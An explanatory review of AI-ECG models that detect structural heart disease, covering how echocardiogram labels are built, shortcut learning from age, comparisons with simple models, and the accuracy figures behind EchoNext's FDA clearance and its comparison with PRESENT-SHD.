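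Several teams have built models for aortic stenosis from different datasets, and most have an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90 in Theriault-Lauzier and colleagues' review. This might mean that the models are approaching the limit of the ECG, but it might equally reflect similar methods and similar errors in the echocardiogram labels. Label errors alone can lower a model's score. If the echocardiogram misclassified a random one in ten people in a group where half had stenosis, a model that was right about every patient would score an AUROC of only 0.90.

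How well an ECG can detect heart disease also depends on who the patients are compared with. It can distinguish patients with aortic stenosis from healthy 40-year-olds much more easily than from 80-year-olds with long-standing high blood pressure, whose hearts have pumped against a similar load.

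## What do AI models learn when they are trained to predict echocardiogram results?

An AI-ECG model learns to use any feature of its inputs that helps predict the label, even if the feature is unrelated to the heart's structure. What it learns therefore depends on how its developers define the labels and which inputs they supply. EchoNext is a useful example because its developers at Columbia University released 100,000 of their paired records, and other researchers have since trained their own models on them.

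### From hospital records to yes-or-no labels

The labels come from echocardiogram reports. *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models* (Do, Do and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ECG is labelled positive for a condition if an echocardiogram within the following year shows it. The rule for negatives is looser. *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG* (2026), which follows EchoNext's approach, gives a negative label to every ECG before the latest echocardiogram if the patient's ejection fraction is above 45%.

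A patient's heart can change a lot in a year. If a heart attack weakens the ventricle six months after a normal ECG, a later echocardiogram can give that ECG a positive label for a condition the patient did not yet have. A weak ventricle can also recover with treatment before the scan, which gives an abnormal ECG a negative label. A shorter gap reduces these errors but leaves fewer pairs for training. *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* (Hughes, Somani and colleagues, 2024) allowed two weeks, and *Comprehensive clinical application analysis of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms* (Lin et al., 2024) allowed seven days. With EchoNext's longer gap, the model learns partly to predict disease that has not yet developed.

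Converting a continuous measurement into a yes-or-no label adds another kind of error. EchoNext's cut-offs include an ejection fraction of 45% or less and a wall at least 1.3 cm thick. Patients just above and just below a cut-off get opposite labels, and a mildly diseased valve gets the same label as a healthy one. Reports can also be vague. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases* (Liang, Sau and colleagues, 2025) used the least severe grade in each report, so "mild to moderate" would count as mild.

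Some report fields are blank, often because the sonographer saw a normal valve and wrote nothing about it. The simplest rule is to treat a blank as absence of disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have aortic stenosis and the field is blank for 10 of them at random. The labels then include only 90 cases, so the model's probabilities will be about a tenth too low. The AUROC barely changes, since a model that separated the two groups perfectly would still score above 0.99. Blanks do more harm when they follow a pattern. For example, in a hurried emergency scan, the sonographer may check only how well the heart pumps. Emergency patients often have a fast heartbeat, so if every blank counts as a healthy valve, the model can learn to associate a fast heartbeat with healthy valves.

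EchoNext also takes seven numbers alongside the waveform: age, sex, the atrial and ventricular rates, and three time intervals from the ECG. The ECG machine measures the intervals automatically and sometimes gets them wrong. In atrial fibrillation there is no P wave and therefore no PR interval, so the missing value is also a clue. Age has almost no measurement error, but it lets the model raise an older patient's score without using the ECG.

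Finally, the data include only people whose doctors ordered an echocardiogram. About three quarters of the patients in EchoNext's test set were in hospital or an emergency department. The model therefore learns to distinguish patients with structural disease from other patients who seemed ill enough to need a scan.

### What training rewards

A neural network turns an ECG into a probability through layers of arithmetic with adjustable weights. Hughes and colleagues' network, which is small, has 159,153 of them. During training, software compares each predicted probability *p* with the label and calculates a penalty:

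−log(*p*) if the label is positive, and −log(1 − *p*) if it is negative

A predicted probability of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.22 if the patient has the disease and 1.61 if not. The software then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this many times over the whole dataset. The penalty depends only on the probability and the label, so the model can reduce it by using signs of an overloaded ventricle, old age, kidney disease or even a particular hospital ward, as long as those signs are more common among patients with positive labels.

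Networks can identify individuals from their ECGs, according to the review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*. This is one reason EchoNext's developers keep all of a patient's recordings in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the network could score well on the test by recognising patients whose labels it was trained on.

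A single network can learn to predict many labels if training adds up the penalties for all of them. Features that help with one condition are then available for the others. Do and colleagues' network for six conditions had an average AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.846 for six separate networks, although the training settings also differed. Sharing a network can make predictions worse for rare conditions. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *EchoBridge* that common findings supply most of the positive examples and can dominate what the network learns. In EchoNext's data, 4% of ECGs are labeled positive for aortic stenosis, compared with 24% for a reduced ejection fraction.

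The conditions also overlap, so a model can predict one by detecting another. Do and colleagues report that 67% of the ECGs labeled with mitral regurgitation are also labeled with reduced ejection fraction. The share among ECGs without mitral regurgitation is about 20%, calculated from their figures. A perfect detector of reduced ejection fraction would flag mitral regurgitation with 67% sensitivity and 80% specificity, an AUROC of 0.74, without using any information about the mitral valve. Their best network scored 0.845. Part of the overlap is physiological, since a dilated ventricle can make the mitral valve leak, but a model that detected only reduced ejection fraction would miss leaks in people whose ventricles still work well.

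### Age as a substitute for disease

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people aged 50, 1% of whom have valve disease, and 1,000 people aged 80, 10% of whom have it. A rule flags everyone aged 80.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 80, flagged | 100 | 900 |
| Aged 50, not flagged | 10 | 990 |

The rule's sensitivity is 91% (100 of 110) and its specificity is 52% (990 of 1,890). For a rule with only two possible outputs, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here about 0.72. Yet the rule contains no information about anyone's valves. Its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, within each age group, the 80-year-olds and the 50-year-olds.

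Age can also inflate the AUROC of a model that does detect disease. Suppose an ECG feature separates people with and without disease with an AUROC of 0.70 at each age, and its values follow bell curves. A model that optimally combines this feature with age has an AUROC of about 0.81 in the whole group. For a doctor choosing which 80-year-olds to scan, the model's AUROC would still be only 0.70.

Networks can estimate age and sex from the waveform, so removing age from the inputs does not solve the problem. *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* reports that ECGs also predict body mass index well. When Lin et al. gave their models age and sex as well as the ECG, the AUROCs rose by only 0.002 to 0.034. Do and colleagues found no gain from adding EchoNext's seven extra numbers to their best network. The waveform probably already supplied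 most of that information.

The best available way to check whether a model does more than estimate age is to measure its accuracy within age groups. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the Columbia mini model, the public version of EchoNext. The AUROC was 0.83 for patients under 60, 0.81 for those in their sixties, 0.78 for those in their seventies and 0.76 for those 80 or older. The average, weighted by the number of patients, is 0.80, compared with 0.82 for all ages together. So the model does much more than estimate age, at least in this hospital, where younger patients probably also have a lot of heart disease. In the general population, where disease is rare in younger people, age could account for more of the model's accuracy.

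Lin et al.'s results show a larger effect for the pulmonary valve. Their model for pulmonary regurgitation had an AUROC of 0.71 in patients under 65 and 0.72 in older patients, but 0.76 to 0.77 across all ages in the two validation groups. We would expect the AUROC to be higher overall than in either age group if age were helping the model, though the estimates are imprecise.

### How much do simple models achieve?

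If a few standard measurements predict a condition almost as well as a deep network does, the network probably relies mostly on signs that cardiologists already know. Hughes and colleagues tested this for an ejection fraction below 35%, using about 41,000 ECGs from Stanford. Their simpler models used measurements that the ECG machine's software makes automatically.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Height of the T wave in lead aVR | 0.77 |
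| Weighted sum of five measurements | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum of 555 measurements | 0.90 |
| Random forest (many combined decision trees) on 555 measurements | 0.92 |
| Deep network on the waveform | 0.94 |

The five-measurement model is short enough to write out:

log-odds = −9.10 + 0.00369*T* + 0.0203*Q* + 0.0197*H* − 0.000476*D* + 0.00673*C*

*T* is the height of the T wave in lead aVR in microvolts, *Q* is the duration of the QRS complex in V3 in milliseconds, and *H* is the heart rate. *D* is the lowest point of the QRS complex in V3, a negative number of microvolts. *C* is the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, in milliseconds and corrected for heart rate. A patient with *T* = −200, *Q* = 90, *H* = 70, *D* = −1,000 and *C* = 420 has a probability of about 3%. With *T* = 50, *Q* = 140, *H* = 95, *D* = −2,000 and *C* = 480, the probability is about 50%. The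 formula does not include age. Damaged muscle could plausibly cause a wide QRS complex and an abnormal T wave.

The deep network's extra accuracy did not carry over well to the UK Biobank, a study of mostly healthy British volunteers. Its AUROC fell to 0.74, while the simpler models performed about as well as they had at Stanford. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the ECG machines process the signal differently, though they could not find any differences by inspection. The estimate of 0.74 is imprecise because only 96 of the 34,280 volunteers had a low ejection fraction, but part of what the network learned may have been specific to Stanford's recordings.

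For structural heart disease as a whole, Zhou and colleagues used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input:

log-odds = constant + weighted sum of EchoNext's seven numbers + *f*₁(*p*₁) + … + *f*₇₁(*p*₇₁)

Each *p* is the estimated probability of a conventional ECG finding, such as atrial fibrillation or an old heart attack, and each *f* is a smooth curve that a doctor can plot and inspect. The seven numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.748 in a simple regression. The full model reached 0.828, compared with 0.820 for the Columbia mini model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Age, sex and a few rates and intervals are therefore enough to achieve about three quarters of the network's improvement in AUROC over guessing (0.5).

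A cardiologist could not necessarily do the same by eye, because the 71 probabilities come from a second neural network, trained on 21,837 ECGs that cardiologists had labelled. A doctor would call the ECG free of hypertrophy whether this network's probability was 2% or 6%, but the additive model can use the difference. The probabilities may also contain hidden information about age.

Do and colleagues found a clearer advantage for deep learning. Averaged over six conditions, the AUROC was 0.80 for a model using 166 calculated ECG features, 0.82 for a network trained from scratch, and 0.85 for their best network, which they had first trained on large numbers of ECGs without echocardiogram labels. The gap looks wider in the area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the average PPV across thresholds, which was 0.33 for the calculated features and 0.43 for the best network. Known signs therefore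 account for most of the ability to detect a low ejection fraction, but the waveform seems to contain additional information about the other conditions.

### What saliency maps can show

Researchers often try to explain a network with a saliency map, which colours the parts of an ECG that most affect the score. The simplest version calculates, for the voltage *x* in lead *l* at time *t*,

|∂(score)/∂*x*(*l*,*t*)|

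One kind of saliency map shows how much the model's score would change if the voltage at each point in the ECG changed slightly. A common alternative, Grad-CAM, uses the network's internal layers to produce a coarser map. Such maps can expose crude faults. For example, if the brightest area lay over the empty padding at the end of a recording, the developers would know something had gone wrong.

A map shows which parts of the ECG affect the network's output, but not why. A highlighted QRS complex in V5 is consistent with aortic stenosis, high blood pressure or a thin chest wall, and a network that estimates age might highlight the same place. Zhou and colleagues add that the highlighted segments often do not match any feature that doctors recognise. The preprint of Hughes and colleagues' *Simple Models Versus Deep Learning in Detecting Low Ejection Fraction* (2024) concludes that attempts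 to explain such networks have mostly fallen short. It also lists shortcuts networks have used in other fields, such as detecting a surgeon's pen marks in photographs of skin.

Liang and colleagues averaged the heartbeats from the 10,000 ECGs with the highest predicted risk of a leaking valve and compared them with those from the 10,000 with the lowest. This method is more informative because it shows how the shapes differ as well as where. High-risk ECGs had a wider QRS complex for all three leaks they studied, while the P wave mattered for mitral and tricuspid regurgitation but not for aortic regurgitation. That fits the anatomy, since the mitral and tricuspid valves open from the atria. But people with high scores are probably also older and sicker, and averaging cannot separate the effects of the valve from those of age and illness.

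### Are false positives early disease?

Many AI-ECG researchers interpret the evidence more favourably. They argue that some "false positives" are early detections. If so, the echocardiogram label is too strict and the measured PPV understates the model's value.

Lin et al. tested five models, each for a different valve condition, at a medical centre and a community hospital in Taiwan. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 51.7% of patients with a false-positive result had at least one other significant finding on the echocardiogram. An echocardiogram would have been useful for these patients, even though the model had predicted the wrong disease. Among patients without aortic stenosis, those flagged by the aortic stenosis model were 8.7 times as likely to have a low ejection fraction as those it did not flag.

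Flagged patients who did not have the disease were also more likely than unflagged patients to develop it later. After three years, 4.6% of them had moderate or severe aortic stenosis, compared with 1.0% of unflagged patients. For tricuspid regurgitation, the figures were 44.9% and 12.8%. But Lin et al. could follow only patients who had another echocardiogram, and doctors tend to repeat the test in people they are worried about. Nearly half of even the unflagged patients developed significant tricuspid regurgitation within nine years, so this was not a typical population.

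Liang and colleagues trained models specifically to predict future disease, using nearly a million pairs from Shanghai. They divided the time after each ECG into intervals and trained the network to estimate when a significant leak would appear. Patients whose follow-up ended early still contributed data up to their last scan. The table shows results for people who had no more than a mild leak at the start. The C-index is similar to the AUROC but accounts for timing. It is the probability that, of two people, the one who develops the disease sooner has the higher score. The hazard ratio compares the rate of new disease in the highest-scoring quarter of people with the rate in the lowest-scoring quarter, adjusted for age and sex.

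| Future condition | C-index, Shanghai | C-index, Boston | Hazard ratio, Shanghai | Hazard ratio, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitral regurgitation | 0.77 | 0.70 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Aortic regurgitation | 0.69 | 0.65 | 3.8 | 1.45 |
| Tricuspid regurgitation | 0.79 | 0.70 | 9.9 | 3.0 |

Age and sex alone cannot explain most of these hazard ratios. The exception is aortic regurgitation in Boston, where the 95% confidence interval (0.88 to 2.37) includes 1, which would mean no difference in risk. Higher scores were also associated with larger atria and ventricles, and in patients who developed a valve leak, scores rose over successive ECGs until the diagnosis. These findings support the idea that the models detect early remodelling.

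But early remodelling can have causes other than valve disease. Years of high blood pressure or atrial fibrillation can enlarge an atrium, and many people with an enlarged atrium never develop a significant leak. The models predicted secondary mitral regurgitation, which abnormal heart muscle causes, better than leaks that begin in the valve itself (C-index 0.71 against 0.66). The models may therefore identify people whose heart muscle is already abnormal, some of whom later develop a leak.

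### Separating early detection from general risk

An age-matched comparison matches each patient who has the disease with others of the same age and sex who do not. A rule that flags every 80-year-old would then have an AUROC of 0.5. Researchers can also match during training, so that age and sex no longer help to predict the label. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography Predicts Left Ventricular Dysfunction and Future Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2022) compared several training strategies for estimating ejection fraction and found that matching by age and sex worked best, with an AUROC of 0.947. The network can therefore detect a weak ventricle without relying on age, though valve disease is a harder test.

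Matching patients on age does not control for other risk factors, such as atrial fibrillation. In Lin et al., the AUROC for mitral regurgitation was 0.71 in patients with atrial fibrillation and 0.80 in those without. One possible explanation is that the model normally uses atrial fibrillation as a clue to mitral regurgitation, which doesn't help when every patient has atrial fibrillation. Another is that atrial fibrillation removes the P wave, which contains real information about the left atrium.

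A good study of early detection would therefore adjust for blood pressure, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and the measurements on the first echocardiogram. It would also repeat the echocardiogram in everyone on a fixed schedule, whatever their ECG score. Liang and colleagues did part of this. Their model with age, sex and a few echocardiogram measurements had a C-index of 0.729 for future mitral regurgitation, and adding the AI-ECG score raised it to 0.742. The gain was 0.026 for aortic regurgitation and 0.030 for tricuspid regurgitation. So the ECG adds information, but not much for someone who has already had an echocardiogram. The AI-ECG alone had a C-index of 0.707 for mitral regurgitation, lower than the 0.729 for the model without it, although they call the AI-ECG superior in their discussion.

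Valve replacement offers another way to test whether a score reflects the load that a narrowed valve puts on the ventricle. If it does, the score should fall in the months after surgery, while the patient's age and medical history barely change. The operation can also damage the heart's conduction pathway and change the ECG, which would make the result harder to interpret.

A model's score for one disease often predicts other diseases about as well, which suggests that the models learn general risk more than signs of a specific disease. In Lin et al.'s data, the scores for different valve conditions had correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 with each other, while the conditions themselves had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.49. *Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction* (Croon et al., 2025) applied five models to ECGs from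 233,689 people, one each for a weak ventricle, aortic stenosis, mitral regurgitation, left ventricular hypertrophy and structural heart disease in general. Each score was associated with its own condition, but about as strongly, or more strongly, with many other cardiovascular diseases. The five models also had similar patterns of association across diseases, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.99 between models.

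However, these scores measure more than general poor health. *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram* shows that ECGs can also reveal disease outside the heart. It describes a network that detected 78 of 566 diseases well at two hospitals, including some that were not cardiovascular. But all five of the models that Croon and colleagues studied were more likely to be associated with cardiovascular diseases than with other kinds, and a model trained to identify a person's sex did not show this pattern.

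## How well do the models detect each condition?

Accuracy varies a lot between conditions. The most detailed evidence is for EchoNext, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in June 2026. Pathwai, the company that sells it, is run by Pierre Elias, who also leads the laboratory at Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian hospital that developed the model. The public summary of the clearance, FDA (2026), contains results for 102,219 patients, with separate figures for six conditions.

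### The test behind the clearance

EchoNext first gives a yes-or-no result for structural heart disease as a whole. It can identify one or more of the six conditions only if that result is yes.

The patients, whose median age was 66, came from four health systems in the United States and Canada. Their doctors had ordered an ECG and an echocardiogram no more than 30 days apart. The summary calls the study retrospective in one place and prospectively enrolled in another, so it is unclear whether Pathwai collected the data as patients arrived or took it from existing records.

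| Condition | Definition | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | Composite label | 34.8% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 0.82 |
| Weak left ventricle | Ejection fraction below 45% | 11.3% | 80.1% | 80.4% | 0.89 |
| Weak right ventricle | Moderate or worse | 3.0% | 76.8% | 82.5% | 0.88 |
| Pulmonary hypertension | Pressure of at least 45 mmHg, or a tricuspid jet of at least 3.2 m/s | 8.9% | 64.1% | 81.1% | 0.81 |
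| Valve regurgitation | Moderate or worse, any of the four valves | 16.4% | 58.2% | 83.9% | 0.80 |
| Aortic stenosis | Moderate or worse | 4.5% | 54.9% | 80.1% | 0.75 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | Severe | 5.9% | 48.2% | 81.3% | 0.72 |

The summary gives no AUROCs. The last column estimates them from the sensitivity and specificity, assuming that the scores of people with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width:

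AUROC ≈ Φ((*z*_sens + *z*_spec) / √2)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The two *z* values are the points where that share equals the sensitivity and the specificity. For aortic stenosis, a specificity of 80.1% means the threshold is 0.85 standard deviations above the average score of people without the disease. A sensitivity of 54.9% means the average score of people with the disease is 0.12 standard deviations above the threshold. The two averages are therefore 0.97 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. For a weak left ventricle, the averages are 1.70 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.89.

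Specificity is between 80% and 84% for all six conditions, so their sensitivities can be compared almost directly. The stenosis output missed roughly 2,100 of the about 4,600 patients with moderate or severe aortic stenosis. The hypertrophy output missed more than half of the severe hypertrophy cases. EchoNext met every minimum sensitivity and specificity that Pathwai had set before the test, so the minimum sensitivity for hypertrophy was at most 48.2%.

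The model may miss a patient's stenosis but still give the general flag, for example because the left ventricle is also weak. The summary omits the share of stenosis patients who receive this flag. The composite's sensitivity of 73.7% can't be used instead, because it covers everyone with structural heart disease, and patients with easily detected conditions raise it. Many patients have more than one condition. The six prevalences add up to 50.0%, so if the composite consists of exactly these six conditions, patients with structural heart disease had an average of 1.4 of them.

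### The research version and its training data

Poterucha, Jing and colleagues described EchoNext in *Nature* in July 2025. Public accounts of the size of its training set differ. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* gives over 700,000 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms, while Columbia University's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* gives more than 1.2 million.

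AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025), a news report on the *Nature* paper, gives a breakdown that reconciles the two figures. The 1.2 million figure is the size of the whole database, which had 1,245,273 pairs from 230,318 patients. The researchers trained the model on 796,816 of those pairs, from 149,819 patients. They kept another 35,780 patients for validation and 44,719 for testing, with one pair each. About 368,000 pairs went unused, presumably the extra recordings of patients in the validation and test sets.

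*EchoNext* (Elias and Finer, 2026), which describes the public dataset, defines the eleven labels combined in the research version's composite. Five cover moderate or worse valve disease: aortic stenosis and regurgitation of each of the four valves. The others are an ejection fraction of 45% or less, a wall at least 1.3 cm thick, moderate or worse right ventricular dysfunction, a moderate or large amount of fluid around the heart, and two measurements that suggest pulmonary hypertension. The cleared product has no separate output for fluid around the heart, and its hypertrophy output covers only severe cases. Elias and Finer put the cut-off for severe thickening at 1.6 cm, but the FDA summary gives no thickness.

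*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research version had an AUROC for the composite of 0.852 on patients from its own hospitals and 0.78 to 0.80 elsewhere. AJMC reports that the best results for single conditions were 0.91 for right ventricular dysfunction and 0.90 for a low ejection fraction, and the worst were 0.80 for fluid around the heart, 0.79 for pulmonary regurgitation, 0.78 for aortic regurgitation and 0.77 for a thickened wall.

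On its own test set, the Columbia mini model, the smaller public version, had an AUROC of 0.86 for aortic stenosis, 0.83 for tricuspid regurgitation and 0.81 for mitral regurgitation. Its AUROC was 0.85 for a low ejection fraction and 0.73 for a thickened wall.

### Why weak pumping is easiest to detect

The number of training examples does not explain this order. The mini model detected right ventricular dysfunction best and a thickened wall worst, although 7.7% of patients in its test set had right ventricular dysfunction and 19.5% had a thickened wall. If the training data had a similar mix, the model was trained on far more examples of the condition it detected worst.

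Physiology explains more of the difference in how well models detect the two conditions. A weak left ventricle is a disorder of the muscle that generates the ECG, while valve disease changes the ECG mainly by affecting that muscle.

The good result for the right ventricle is more surprising, since the left ventricle dominates the QRS complex. A likely reason is that moderate or severe right ventricular dysfunction seldom occurs alone. It often follows left ventricular failure or serious lung disease, each of which has its own effects on the ECG. The model may therefore detect the underlying illness more than the weak right ventricle itself.

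Hypertrophy is hard to detect partly because ECG voltage is a poor guide to wall thickness, a problem that also limits the Sokolow-Lyon and Cornell criteria. Otabor and colleagues attribute the mini model's low score to mild thickening, and it did better on more severe cases when they tested it at another hospital. But the cleared product is meant to detect only severe hypertrophy, and it still misses half of those cases. This may be partly because its comparison group includes people with moderate hypertrophy, whose ECGs can look much the same.

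Measurement error blurs the boundary further. If a sonographer's measurements have a standard deviation of 1 mm around the true value, a wall that is really 15 mm thick will measure 16 mm or more about one time in six. Walls of 15 mm are more common than walls of 17 mm, so the severe group wrongly includes more people than it wrongly excludes.

The figure for regurgitation combines all four valves, but detection differs between them. In the mini model's test set, 6.5% of patients had significant tricuspid regurgitation and 6.2% had mitral regurgitation, compared with 1.2% for aortic and 0.4% for pulmonary regurgitation. If the FDA test had a similar mix, the sensitivity of 58.2% mostly reflects mitral and tricuspid regurgitation. Aortic regurgitation is probably harder to detect. Liang and colleagues trained a separate model for each valve and reported AUROCs of 0.88 for mitral, 0.89 for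 tricuspid and 0.82 for aortic regurgitation in Shanghai. All three were lower in Boston, where aortic regurgitation again had the lowest.

Aortic stenosis ranked differently among the conditions in the two tests. At Columbia, the mini model detected it about as well as a low ejection fraction, with an AUROC of 0.86. In the FDA test, aortic stenosis ranked second from last, with an estimated AUROC of 0.75, even though the full EchoNext had far more training data than the mini model. Age may explain some of the gap, because it helps a model more in a group with many younger patients, and the FDA group was slightly older than Columbia's. The proportion of severe cases may also have differed.

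### Models built for valve disease

Reported results for models that detect only valve disease are generally better than those for EchoNext's valve outputs. The Mayo Clinic model that Cohen-Shelly and colleagues published in 2021 had an AUROC of 0.85 for moderate to severe aortic stenosis, with 78% sensitivity and 74% specificity. Abbaoui and colleagues note that it worked best in patients with no other illnesses, which fits the idea that high blood pressure and other heart disease produce ECGs similar to those of aortic stenosis. In older patients its sensitivity was higher and its specificity lower, as happens when a model gives higher scores to older people in general.

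A Korean test makes it unlikely that the Mayo model depends mainly on age. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* (2025) compared 1,095 patients with moderate to severe stenosis to 4,330 patients without it, matched by age and sex. The AUROC was again 0.85. At the study's threshold, the model detected 83% of the cases but wrongly flagged 35% of the patients without moderate to severe stenosis.

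ValveNet, which Elias and colleagues published in 2022, covered aortic stenosis, aortic regurgitation and mitral regurgitation. Abbaoui and colleagues give its sensitivity as 78% and its specificity as 73%. EchoNext's sensitivity for aortic stenosis is more than 20 points lower, partly because its threshold is stricter. The threshold doesn't explain the whole difference, because ValveNet also has a higher AUROC by the formula used for the table (about 0.84, against EchoNext's 0.75 for aortic stenosis and 0.80 for regurgitation). ValveNet's patients also differed from EchoNext's.

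Two studies from October 2026 suggest that the signal matters more than the algorithm. *A screening method for aortic valve disease based on spectral analysis* used one lead from a portable device in 2,503 patients. Its better model detected moderate or severe aortic stenosis with 58% sensitivity and 65% specificity, not much better than guessing. Only 62 patients had the disease, so the true sensitivity could be from about 46% to 70%.

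In *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model*, Saito and colleagues combined a single-lead ECG with a phonocardiogram, a recording of the heart's sounds. In 951 patients, 70 of whom had moderate or worse stenosis, the AUROC was 0.963, with 93% sensitivity and 88% specificity. Blood passing through a narrowed valve becomes turbulent and produces a murmur, so the sound comes directly from the valve and does not depend on how the heart muscle has adapted. The model may perform less well in screening, however. In a letter about the study, Kothamasu, Sultana and Turaka (2026) object that every patient already had an echocardiogram booked, whereas the model is meant to help doctors decide who needs one. Some of those patients had probably been referred because a doctor had heard a murmur, and loud murmurs are the easiest for a model to detect.

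### Why hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is the exception

Models detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the inherited form of thickening, far better than they detect thickening in general. In 2020 Ko and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.96, with 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Chen and colleagues describe two later studies with similar results. Siontis and colleagues tested the Mayo Clinic's model in Switzerland, the United Kingdom and South Korea and found an overall AUROC of 0.92. Sangha and colleagues trained a model on ECG images, and its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.95 in four datasets.

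The disease changes the muscle's structure as well as its thickness. The cells are disordered, often with scar tissue between them, which disturbs how the electrical signal spreads and how the muscle recovers after each beat. This commonly causes deep inverted T waves and abnormal Q waves (an initial downward deflection of the QRS complex). A heart thickened by high blood pressure can have a much more ordinary ECG.

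Siontis and colleagues also used a narrower label, counting patients only if they had a thick wall and no other cause for it. EchoNext's label depends on thickness alone, so it includes thickening from high blood pressure, aortic stenosis, inherited disease and amyloidosis. Some of these raise the voltage on the ECG and others lower it, so a model has no single pattern to learn.

Part of the advantage may come from the choice of patients. Ko and colleagues drew theirs from a single referral centre, where advanced and typical cases are common, and most people without the disease have normal heart walls. Doctors have more difficulty telling the inherited disease from thickening caused by high blood pressure. The comparison group can also make a large difference in detecting cardiac amyloidosis. Chen and colleagues report that one model had an AUROC of 0.84 overall, but only 0.75 among patients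 whose ECGs showed left ventricular hypertrophy.

Even an accurate model finds few cases of a rare disease. When Love and colleagues ran a model for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy on 145,848 ECGs, it produced 4,348 alerts. Of the patients who received an alert, 217 enrolled in the study, and 17 of them had the disease.

### What a composite label does to the score

Combining several conditions into one composite label can raise PPV when each condition is rare, as Ulloa-Cerna and colleagues showed with *rECHOmmend* in 2022. Their composite was positive in 17.9% of patients. At a threshold that caught 90% of those patients, the PPV was 42%, compared with 1% to 31% for models trained on one disease at a time.

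However, the composite model did not rank patients better than the single-disease models did. Its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the others. Its PPV was higher because its target was more common. A sensitivity of 90% and a PPV of 42% at this prevalence imply a specificity of about 73%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a model for a disease that affects 1% of patients would have a PPV of only 3%.

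The choice of conditions also changes the AUROC. If we sort the patients with a positive label into types, so that each belongs to exactly one, the composite's AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …

Each *w* is the share of positive patients who belong to that type. Each *A* is the probability that a patient of that type scores higher than someone with a negative label.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a weak ventricle, 100 have a moderately thickened wall and 800 have neither. It scores a person with a weak ventricle higher than a person with neither condition 90% of the time, and a person with a thickened wall higher than a person with neither 75% of the time. If the composite includes both conditions, its AUROC is the average of 0.90 and 0.75, or about 0.83.

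Now suppose the researchers stop counting moderate thickening as disease. The 100 people with thickened walls move to the negative group, and someone with a weak ventricle scores higher than one of them about 73% of the time if the scores follow bell curves. The new AUROC is (800 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.73)/900, or 0.88, which is 0.05 higher than before even though the model, the people and their scores haven't changed.

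### Comparing EchoNext with PRESENT-SHD

These effects complicate any comparison with PRESENT-SHD, which Dhingra and colleagues developed at Yale New Haven Hospital and reported in *Ensemble Deep Learning Algorithm for Structural Heart Disease Screening Using Electrocardiographic Images* (2025). The model reads a picture of the ECG instead of the digital signal, so it also works on printouts and smartphone photographs. Separate neural networks estimate the probability of each disease, and a second model, made of many small decision trees, combines their outputs into one score. The researchers trained the system on 261,228 ECGs from 93,693 patients.

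PRESENT-SHD had an AUROC of 0.886 at Yale and 0.854 to 0.900 at four other US hospitals. EchoNext had lower AUROCs, 0.852 at its own hospitals and 0.78 to 0.80 elsewhere, but the figures aren't directly comparable because PRESENT-SHD has a narrower target. It covers an ejection fraction below 40%, moderate or severe disease of the aortic or mitral valve, and severe hypertrophy, defined as a septum (the wall between the ventricles) thicker than 1.5 cm together with a ventricle that fills poorly. The target for the research version of EchoNext includes some conditions that PRESENT-SHD's does not: a wall of 1.4 cm, a leaking tricuspid valve and high pressure in the lungs.

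Leaving out thickened walls and pulmonary hypertension probably helps PRESENT-SHD, since they are among the conditions the mini model detects worst. Leaving out right ventricular dysfunction, which EchoNext detects best, probably hurts PRESENT-SHD. PRESENT-SHD's developers also required an echocardiogram within 30 days of the ECG, while EchoNext's allowed up to a year.

The published sensitivities are also hard to compare, because the models use different thresholds. PRESENT-SHD detected 90% of cases at Yale but wrongly flagged 34% of people without disease (a specificity of 66%). At the other hospitals, it detected 93% to 96% of cases and wrongly flagged almost half of the people without disease. EchoNext uses a stricter threshold, so it misses more cases but raises fewer false alarms.

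One PRESENT-SHD result is closer to screening. In ELSA-Brasil, a Brazilian population study, 3,014 adults had both an ECG and an echocardiogram because the study protocol required them, not because a doctor suspected heart disease. Only 3% had structural heart disease by the model's definition. The AUROC was 0.853, with 88% sensitivity and 62% specificity. With only about 90 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.811 to 0.897.

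Comparing PRESENT-SHD with ADAPT-HEART is somewhat fairer because both models detect a composite of low ejection fraction, left-sided valve disease and severe hypertrophy. ADAPT-HEART uses a single lead so that it can work with wearable devices. Abbaoui and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.879 for it, almost the same as PRESENT-SHD's 0.886. One lead may therefore contain most of the information these models use to detect the composite, even if it is not enough to detect aortic stenosis well.

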